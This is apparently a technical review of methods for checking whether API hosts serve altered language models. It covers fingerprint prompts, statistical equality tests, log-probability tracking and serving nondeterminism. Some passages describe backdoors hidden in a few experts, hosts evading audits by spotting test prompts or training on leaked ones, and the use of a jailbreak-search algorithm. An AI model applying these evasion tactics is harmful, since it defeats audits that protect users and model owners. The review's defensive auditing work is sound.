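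The tests covered Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with ten altered models for each kind of tampering. Five prompts together detected at least 99.2% of the changes in every case. Single prompts varied more, detecting full fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B every time but 8-bit quantisation of Qwen2.5-7B only 43.4% of the time. They nearly always detected when the host swapped in a model from another family, but they detected only 66.6% of swaps from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B and 74.2% of swaps in the other direction.

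ESF detected tampering more often when the host of the tampered model sampled from fewer tokens. With a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the detection rate was 98.2% when the host used the top 10 tokens and 59.8% when it used the top 50. The paper doesn't explain this result. One would expect the reverse, because a tampered model's top 10 tokens are more likely to be on the original list than the next 40.

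### RESF: steep but predictable answers

RESF, from the same research group, starts from the statistics of the check. If tampering changes the weights by Δ, the difference between the old and new distributions of the next token is approximately

D ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can distinguish samples from the two distributions. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities react to each combination of weight changes. The owner doesn't know Δ, so Hu and colleagues look for prompts with a large trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. But the trace includes a separate gradient for each of the 150,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary.

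They replace it with the gradient of a single number, the entropy H, which is high when the model is undecided. They show that

tr F ≥ ‖∇H‖² / (log V)²,

so a prompt with a large entropy gradient must also have a fairly large trace. A steep entropy isn't enough, because an undecided model gives unpredictable answers even when nobody has altered it. RESF therefore maximises

J = ‖∇H‖ − λH,

where λ sets the penalty for entropy.

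A case with two tokens shows how this differs from searching for a tie. Let m be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the more likely token. The absolute rate at which the entropy changes with m is m·p(1 − p). This rate is zero at an exact tie (m = 0), where the entropy is at its maximum, and greatest when m is about 1.54 and p is about 82%. The entropy penalty moves the optimum further from the tie. RESF therefore selects quite different inputs from IBSF and the other boundary methods for classifiers, which search for ties.

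On the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor, prompts optimised for both a large gradient and low entropy detected 89.40% of changes, compared with 64.28% for prompts optimised only for a large gradient and 42.85% for prompts optimised only for low entropy.

The search starts with 20 random tokens, treats their vectors as continuous, and adjusts them for 500 steps to raise J. It then spends 200 steps turning the vectors into real tokens with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm best known for finding prompts that bypass safety training. In its usual form, the algorithm uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a sample of them, and keeps the one that works best. According to the paper's introduction, RESF avoids computationally heavy second-order operations, but according to its limitations section, the search still needs second derivatives. The entropy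 shortcut reduces the number of gradients, but the program still has to differentiate one of them.

### RESF's two tests

For each prompt, the owner records every token with a probability above 1% at a temperature of 0.7, which is meant to be near the top of the range hosts use. The checker then sends the prompt up to 100 times and applies two tests.

The first test, Rule E, reports tampering if a token that isn't on the list appears too early. If an intact model produces such tokens with probability p_out, and the owner accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the rule applies to the first

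N = ⌈ log(1 − α) / log(1 − p_out) ⌉

queries. With p_out = 0.1% and α = 1%, the fraction is 10.05, which rounds up to 11 queries. An intact model produces an unlisted token within 11 queries 1.09% of the time, slightly more than the owner allowed. Rounding down to 10 would keep the rate just below 1%.

The rounding matters more when p_out is larger. If 5% of the probability is outside the list, the fraction is 0.2, which the formula rounds up to one query. The false-alarm rate is then 5%, five times the limit. Rounding down would give zero queries and switch the rule off, which is correct because no single answer can meet a 1% limit in this case. A list that leaves out every token below 1% could easily miss several percent of the probability.

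The second test, Rule P, asks whether a change of temperature could explain the answers. Lowering the temperature raises every probability to the same power β and rescales the results to add up to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β, with β ≥ 1.

If the recorded probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, halving the temperature gives β = 2 and changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature could produce 45%, 45% and 10%. After each query from the 30th onward, the checker finds the β that best fits the answers so far and uses a chi-squared test to measure the remaining mismatch. To account for the repeated testing, it divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 71, the largest possible number of tests.

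This is a sensible way to allow for temperature, but it works poorly with low-entropy prompts. If only two tokens are on the list, the shape test can detect little, because some temperature will fit almost any split between them as long as the more probable token's share doesn't fall.

A chi-squared test also usually needs an expected count of at least five per category. With p_out = 0.1%, the expected number of unlisted tokens in 30 queries is 0.03. If one appears, it adds (1 − 0.03)²/0.03, or about 31, to the statistic, while the threshold for a list of three tokens is about 14.5. One unlisted token can therefore trigger Rule P up to about the 60th query, long after Rule E has stopped applying. An intact model would produce an unlisted token within 60 queries about 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% allowed for Rule P in the experiments.

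Hu and colleagues measured lower false-alarm rates than this, between 0.24% and 1.52% for single prompts on the five models. In a separate test on intact models, the rate was 0.03% at a temperature of 0.1 and 2.12% at 1.0. Low temperatures make tampering harder to detect, because the altered model also tends to output its most likely token. At 0.1, five prompts still detected more than 84% of backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

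The table compares ESF and RESF on ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation. Each range covers the same five model types.

| Change | ESF, one prompt (%) | RESF, one prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72.0–100 | 75.3–87.7 |
| Fine-tuning of the last three layers | 45.6–95.2 | 50.4–73.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56.2–80.0 | 32.0–64.1 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43.4–66.2 | 37.9–82.3 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 55.6–81.2 | 62.1–86.4 |

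The newer method, RESF, isn't clearly more sensitive than ESF, even though it may send each prompt 100 times while ESF sends it once. RESF's main advantage is that it doesn't require the host to sample from the top 50 tokens. It can also check more than the first token. With three optimised tokens, the detection rate for a LoRA backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 42.25% to 68.87%, but each extra token requires another full search.

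### Errors in the false-alarm claims

Hu and colleagues also try to prove that low entropy prevents false alarms. Their Proposition 5.1 states that the probability that an intact model outputs a token other than its most probable one is at most H / log V, where H is the entropy and V is the vocabulary size. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, H is log 2 = 0.693 and log V is 11.92. The proposition then gives a limit of 0.058, but the true probability is 0.5.

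The mistake is in the choice of the worst case. The proof spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. But spreading it out produces a lot of entropy from very little probability, so for a given entropy this is the case in which the answer differs least often. The worst case concentrates the remaining probability on few tokens. A valid limit follows from the fact that entropy is the average of −log pᵢ. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so H ≥ −log p*, where p* is the probability of the favourite. The answer therefore differs from the favourite with a probability of at most

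1 − e^(−H).

For the two equally likely tokens, this gives exactly 0.5. For an entropy of 0.1, it gives 0.095, while the proposition gives 0.008. Low entropy still helps, but at 0.1 it helps about twelve times less than the paper suggests. Rules E and P don't use the proposition, so the error doesn't affect the measured rates.

According to a second proposition, tampering must reduce the most likely token's probability in proportion to the prompt's sensitivity. The proof assumes that the tamperer changes the weights in the direction that reduces this probability fastest, but someone trying to avoid detection would do the opposite.

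The published rates for sets of prompts are harder to reconcile. ESF reports tampering if any prompt in the set gives an unlisted token, so adding prompts can only raise the false-alarm rate. Bai and colleagues tested an intact Qwen2.5-0.5B whose host sampled from the top 100 tokens instead of 50. They report false alarms in 11.2% of checks with one prompt but only 2.8% with five. They choose the first of the five at random from the same pool as the single prompts, so on average the set should do no better than 11.2%. If the other four prompts are typical, the rate should be

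1 − (1 − 0.112)⁵ ≈ 45%.

An appendix on mismatched sampling settings repeats the figure of 2.8% but doesn't explain why it is lower.

RESF's results show the same pattern. On all five models, the reported false-alarm rate is lower with five prompts than with one, falling from 1.52% to 0.54% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The detection rates for five prompts also look too high. A single prompt detected LoRA fine-tuning of that model 37.88% of the time. If five prompts are chosen at random, all five should miss it at least 8% of the time, so the detection rate should be no higher than about 92%, but the paper reports 98.78%. A test that combined the answers to all five prompts before deciding might improve both rates, but the paper describes only a test for a single prompt. Until someone repeats these experiments with a stated rule for combining prompts, the single-prompt rates are safer to rely on for both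 methods.

### Cost and strange wording

Generating the prompts is slow but practical for an owner who does it once per release. ESF needs 147 seconds per prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, so the full pool of 2,500 candidates would take about 102 hours on the same two graphics cards. For LLaMA-3-8B it would take nearly nine days. Hu and colleagues generated 100 RESF prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model in about eight hours, or 288 seconds each. Each additional permitted version, such as a 4-bit one, would probably need its own search.

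The prompts look nothing like normal text, so a dishonest host can easily recognise them and send them to an unaltered copy of the model. Bai and colleagues measured the perplexity of 20-token passages on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Passages from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, averaged 20.29, while ESF's prompts averaged more than 5.5 million and RESF's averaged 5,729.

Making ESF's prompts more natural makes them less sensitive. When Bai and colleagues started from ordinary instructions and penalised changes of meaning, the prompts' average perplexity fell to 65.79, but one prompt detected tampering only 27.6% of the time and five together detected it 93.4% of the time. Without the penalty, a single prompt detected each kind of tampering with this model at least 45.6% of the time.

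Both groups also tried hiding the unusual tokens in longer text. For RESF, they split a 20-token prompt into four pieces and inserted them at regular intervals in 100 tokens of ordinary instructions. This reduced the average perplexity to 32.19, but mostly by averaging over more text. If the surrounding tokens have the usual perplexity of about 22, that of the inserted tokens must still be around 230. A host that examined the text a few tokens at a time could probably find them. Hu and colleagues give no detection rates for these longer prompts, and Bai and colleagues describe theirs only as comparably high.

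A host that obtains some of the prompts can also train its altered model to answer them correctly. In a test on ESF, the detection rate for single leaked prompts eventually fell to zero, while prompts the attacker hadn't seen still worked nearly as well as before. This agrees with the results for classifiers.

### Using nearly tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also uses ties, but it detects changes from randomly sampled answers. It calls a prompt a border input if at least two tokens tie for the highest score. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the weights raises one score by 0.05. At temperature τ, the probability of that token becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.05/τ)). At a temperature of 1, it rises from 50% to only 51.2%, but at 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, so a handful of answers is enough to notice the change. More generally,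 the paper proves that if there is a tie, the signal-to-noise ratio of the answers grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, for almost any direction of weight change. If one token is clearly ahead, the signal disappears.

Exact ties come almost entirely from rounding. In the bfloat16 format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so different scores often round to the same value. Small variations in a server's arithmetic can also change which of two nearly tied scores is higher.

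This makes border inputs easy to find without access to the weights. The paper's method, B3IT, sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. It found between 105 and 1,182 such prompts among 20,000 candidates per model. The checker then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers, and three more times at each later check.

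The simplest version of the test reports a change if the set of observed tokens differs. With only three queries per prompt, an intact model that outputs either of two tokens with equal probability would give the same one all three times in 25% of cases, so at least one of five prompts would cause a false alarm in 76% of checks. Ten queries per prompt would bring this below 1%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved, averaged this over five prompts, and compared the average with a threshold.

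The B3IT study covered nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning, pruning or random noise. It measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an intact one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. B3IT reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier black-box method in the comparison reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. These figures can't be compared directly with the detection rates of ESF and RESF, which the study didn't include.

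The choice of prompt matters much less if the host also returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect one step of fine-tuning with the single letter "x" as the prompt.

B3IT suggests that finding a sensitive prompt doesn't require a search that takes a lot of compute. An owner with the weights could run ordinary text through the model once and compare the two highest token scores at every position. Any passage that ends where those scores nearly tie is a candidate prompt, with natural wording and no gradients to compute. None of these papers tests this method, and it would work well only on hosts that allow a very low temperature. Near ties are also the first answers to change when a host switches hardware, so the owner would have to measure that variation before treating a change as tampering.

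### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models use a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward layer is split into separate networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. If somebody alters an expert that the router doesn't choose for any token of a prompt, the answer to that prompt stays exactly the same. This is similar to a ReLU neuron that outputs zero, except that a whole block of weights has no effect.

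Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, one token misses a given expert with probability 120/128. A 20-token prompt, the length that ESF and RESF use, misses it with probability

(120/128)²⁰ ≈ 27.5%.

That leaves about 35 of the layer's 128 experts unchecked. Five such prompts contain 100 tokens in total and miss a given expert 0.16% of the time. But a model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers with 128 experts each, so the five prompts would still miss about 19 of its 12,032 experts on average. The owner would need about 217 tokens for a 99% chance of using every expert at least once.

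Real routers send similar tokens to the same experts, so a set of meaningless prompts could use some experts repeatedly and others never. If an expert processes only an early token, it affects the answer indirectly, through attention, and the effect may be too small to notice. One-token prompts, like those in B3IT, reach very few experts by themselves, although the chat template adds other tokens around them.

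This doesn't matter for many kinds of tampering. Quantisation usually changes most of the experts, and full fine-tuning also changes the attention layers that every token passes through. The danger is a backdoor confined to a few experts that ordinary text seldom uses. An owner could guard against it by recording the router's choices for each candidate prompt and repeatedly selecting the prompt that uses the most experts not yet covered, much as He and colleagues did with neurons. ESF selects prompts by the distance between hidden states, which might cover many experts but isn't designed to.

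This work includes no controlled test of sensitive prompts on a mixture-of-experts model. The controlled tests of ESF, RESF and B3IT all used models in which every token passes through all the weights. Chauvin and colleagues did find border inputs on commercial services that host mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also noticed lasting changes in the answers of two services offering DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because the hosts had switched to a newer version, but the hosts didn't confirm this. Replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than changing one expert. Watermarking research on these models has concentrated on other goals. For example, PathMark, a 2026 scheme cited in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, uses path watermarks to protect intellectual property. A useful first experiment would be to alter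 one expert at a time in an open model and count how many of the changes a set of prompts detects.

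## Separating tampering from ordinary variation in a hosted language model

ESF and RESF report tampering when a host gives answers that the intact model should almost never give. This works only if the owner knows how much an intact model's answers vary. Some variation may remain even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the token with the highest score. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 ordinary prompts to commercial hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at temperature zero, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies.

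### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again.

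A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The program that does this, called a kernel, may split the sum differently, and so round it differently, when there is more work. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, so the rounding in one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines called this changing load the primary reason answers vary. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

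Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" over "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same problems with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In bfloat16, over 90% of its answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Long answers contain more near ties, so a check that uses only the first token avoids most of this variation, unless it is designed to target near ties, as B3IT is.

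The host can also alter the answers without changing the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025, and xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees. Infrastructure faults can also alter the answers. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

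### What deterministic serving offers

SGLang and its main competitor, vLLM, now have modes that fix the order of additions, so that other users' requests shouldn't affect the result. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as token scores that are identical to the last bit, at every position, for any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state, given a fixed model and deployment.

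Existing deterministic modes don't always produce identical results. Qin and colleagues varied the batch, split prompts into chunks, reused cached results, and compared text processed in one pass with text generated token by token. They tested two versions of the attention kernel in each program. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between one-pass and token-by-token processing. With Gemma-3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

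Speed has been the main obstacle to deterministic serving. Xin and colleagues found that each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as usual in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why hosts mostly limit these modes to debugging and verification. Newer designs are faster. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than the usual deterministic method. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the few values that determine which kernel runs, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal serving.

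If a host used such a mode, an owner could return to the simple rule for classifiers, that one wrong answer proves something has changed. But the guarantee covers only one exact setup, including the type and number of processors and the software version, which the host would have to disclose and the owner would have to reproduce. Computing in 32 bits also reduces differences between processors, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit serving and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Until hosts adopt something like this, a verifier usually has to compare distributions of answers.

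### How many answers a comparison needs

The intact model in the earlier example answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Suppose the host's altered model gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Both models give the same three answers, so only the frequencies can reveal the change.

A verifier collects 100 answers from each model and happens to get exactly these proportions. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two counts for answer i, the chi-squared statistic for equal samples is

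χ² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (aᵢ + bᵢ) = 10²/110 + 0²/60 + 10²/30 ≈ 4.24.

With three possible answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 5.99. The statistic is only 4.24, so the verifier can't reject the claim that the models are the same. With 200 answers from each model and the same proportions, the statistic doubles to 8.48 and exceeds the threshold.

The next table shows how many answers the verifier needs from each model to detect the change 80% of the time.

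| Probability moved from "Yes" to "No" | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 230 |
| 5 points | About 790 |
| 2 points | About 4,500 |
| 1 point | About 17,000 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many queries, because the random error in a frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. An owner who can compute the intact model's probabilities exactly has to sample only the hosted model, and needs about 8,300 answers to detect a shift of one percentage point.

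A dishonest host can make tampering harder to detect by serving the altered model to only some users. If the altered model answers 20% of requests, a 10-point shift appears as a 2-point shift overall, and the verifier needs about 20 times as many answers to detect it.

### Comparing whole answers

Longer answers carry more information, but two samples of 50-token texts may have no complete answer in common. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, deal with this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let k be this count, y and y′ two answers from the reference model, and z and z′ two answers from the host. For each prompt, their statistic estimates

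MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy and E for an average over random answers. In the one-token example above, two intact answers agree 46% of the time, two altered answers 38%, and one of each 41%. The MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.38 − 0.82 = 0.02, while two identical distributions would give zero.

To decide whether a value is too large, the verifier pools both sets of answers, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the verifier reports a difference. The statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss a change in which tokens occur together.

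Using 250 answers in total, the test detected several kinds of quantisation and watermarking at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference most owners would allow anyway.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. This is a good rule for any owner with a list of permitted versions, because an intact host can cause a false alarm only if it fails the comparison with its own version. Adding versions therefore doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

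The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity. By the same measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity model's answers were also less varied than the reference, which could result from altered weights or just a lower temperature than requested. The audit shows that users got different answers than Meta's weights would give, but it doesn't establish why.

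### Ranking one answer per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, and a host could notice it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the host only once and sample repeatedly from their own copy of the model. They use 100 prompts from real conversations and generate 100 local answers to each.

Their copy scores every answer by its average log-rank. The most probable token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score. The test then finds what share of the local answers score lower than the host's answer, breaking ties at random. For an intact model, this percentile is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The verifier sorts the n percentiles into r₁ to rₙ and measures their departure from even spacing with the Cramér–von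 Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over hosts that replaced anywhere from none to all of their answers. The test allows 5% false alarms, so chance performance would score about 0.05. For 4-bit quantisation the score was 0.39 to 0.64, depending on the model. For 8-bit quantisation it was 0.13 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.049 on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, no better than chance. Hidden system prompts designed to bypass safety training were much easier to detect, with scores of at least 0.858.

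The study also shows how ordinary differences cause false alarms. When the same weights ran on another type of processor, the rank test flagged a difference in 5.8 to 9.4% of trials and the equality test in 8.4 to 14.2%, although both had a nominal false alarm rate of at most 5%. The equality test also flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. The test compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted everything by one place. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21.1%.

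### Asking for a random number

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses ten such questions in four languages to test a model's identity.

The test measures the difference between two distributions p and q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(p‖m) + ½D(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Bruckner averages it over the questions and accepts the host's claim if the result is below a threshold.

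Across 165 models, the full set of 40 prompts gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that the threshold can be set so that the test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. For the true claims, however, this experiment compared two halves of the same collection of answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have altered the model, and others may have used different software or settings.

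### Tracking log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. This removes the noise from random sampling, although the values still fluctuate with the load. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking averages each token's value over several requests, then compares the averages from two periods:

S = (1/T) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i and T is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S would be by chance.

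In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146. LoRA was harder to detect than full fine-tuning, probably because it changes the weights less. After one training step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the LoRA update was about 3,000 times smaller than the full fine-tuning update.

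The main limitation is access. Only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it made changes regularly. A new processor or kernel can also shift log-probabilities, so the 37 suspected changes were not necessarily changes to the weights.

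| Test | What the verifier needs | Queries to the host | Smallest change detected | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text, and answers from a reference | 250 | One pass of full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, detected more than half the time | Shuffling, or repeated samples from the reference |
| Rank-based test | Text, and the reference weights | 100 | One pass of LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples | Known distribution of ω² for an intact model, with a 5% limit |
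| Random-choice questions | Text, and a trusted service | 240 for an equal error rate of 9.5% | A different model; no controlled tests of small edits | Threshold from known pairs of models |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities, and earlier results | 10 in the tests | One step of full fine-tuning | Shuffling; on live services, a jump of at least 12 standard deviations |

### Quantised and partly substituted models

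Cai and colleagues tested the text-based methods against a host that tries to avoid detection. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Asking a model to identify itself was no more useful, because models usually gave their correct family name but not their precision, and a system prompt could make them give another name.

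The equality test did little better on the smaller models, detecting 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time and often only about 5%. The high median in Gao and colleagues' experiments is therefore a poor guide to how well the test works on a particular model. On larger models the test worked better when every answer came from the quantised version, but when only 20% did, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. This drop is expected from the small-vocabulary example, and detecting such a mixture takes many more queries.

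Benchmark scores are weaker still, because they reduce each answer to right or wrong. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Each score had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, so a single run of each could easily fail to tell the two models apart. The 8-bit version of Gemma-2-9B even scored slightly higher than the original. Benchmark questions are also public, so a host can recognise them and send them to the intact model.

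Smaller benchmarks are noisier. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model at temperature zero on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, varying only the hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these settings.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users can reliably catch a determined host, and they recommend hardware attestation instead. That seems right for a host that hides its changes carefully. But many of the differences in the audits above were large and probably not hidden, and simple tests are good at finding such differences.

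### Ordinary prompts or sensitive prompts

An owner with the weights can usually detect small edits with fewer queries by using sensitive prompts. ESF sends five prompts once each, and B3IT makes 15 requests per check, compared with 100 to 250 for the tests on ordinary text. The difference matters most for a narrow backdoor. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, so ordinary prompts can reveal training on another subject. But an attacker who kept ordinary answers close to the original could make that side effect very small, which would increase the number of queries needed to detect it.

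Ordinary prompts are much harder for a host to recognise, particularly when the verifier sends each one only once. They also require no search, whereas ESF and RESF need hours of computing for each model. The verifier can replace the prompts after every audit and can choose them from their own work, so the test covers the behaviour that matters to them. The verifier could sensibly run a small check every hour and a larger test when the check detects a change.

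### When the owner publishes no weights

A customer of a closed model can't run the rank-based test, but can use the owner's service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for eight model configurations from three unofficial resellers. In the equality test, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

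Customers can also compare hosts or models. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. That is almost the same as the median distance between two halves of one model's answers, 0.140. Such a comparison can show that two services are suspiciously similar, or that two hosts of the same model disagree, but not which host has the original.

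The remaining option is to record a service's answers now and look for changes later. Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting Mistral-7B requests to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks at those endpoints' prices would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. This method can't detect tampering that happened before the first recording, so the customer should make that recording when they have some reason to trust the service, for example from the model owner's own service on the day of release.

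An owner could help without releasing the weights by publishing signed answer distributions for a set of prompts. But a host could then learn the prompts and treat them specially, so it would be safer for the owner to keep them secret and test hosts on customers' behalf.

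## Checking a diffusion model through the images it makes

When a host runs a language model, a checker can count the tokens it returns. A text-to-image model instead returns a picture of perhaps a million pixels. The picture has no label and changes with the starting noise, so no list could hold all the acceptable pictures. Pictures are also slow to make. In the tests for *PromptLA*, which used two consumer graphics cards, each picture took about 5 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 60 seconds with FLUX.1. A few hundred queries, a routine number for text, can therefore take hours.

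A host can also change the pictures without touching the text encoder, denoiser or decoder. The sampler, which sets the number of denoising steps and how much noise to remove at each, has no weights but affects every picture. One of its settings is the guidance scale η. At each step the denoiser usually predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the predictions:

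ε̂ = ε(empty) + η · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty)).

A larger η makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. A host that lowers η from 7.5 to 5 hasn't altered any weights, but all its pictures will look different. The owner has to set such settings to fixed values before a check, or changes to them will cause false alarms.

### What a fixed seed settles

A seed is a number from which the program computes the starting noise. If the checker can set the seed, most of the randomness disappears, and a trivial comparison of pictures can then tell two models apart, according to *PromptLA*. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much variation remains. They tested six image generators, four of them diffusion models, on three types of graphics card. When they repeated a run with the same prompt, seed, batch and setup, the pictures were identical to the last bit.

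An owner could therefore treat a single changed pixel as proof that something had changed if the host always ran requests in one fixed way, but hosts serve requests in batches, and batching changed nearly every picture. The changes were small for SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over 632 pairs of pictures generated in 16-bit arithmetic, the average pixel moved by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The pairs averaged 0.013 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical pictures, and the worst pair scored 0.097.

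Other models varied much more, and the number format mattered. Batching had no effect on HiDream-O1 in bfloat16 or with 8-bit integers, but it changed the structure of the model's pictures in an 8-bit floating-point format. The two autoregressive models, which build a picture token by token, were affected more than any of the diffusion models. For one of them, moving to another type of card changed every picture about as much as batching did.

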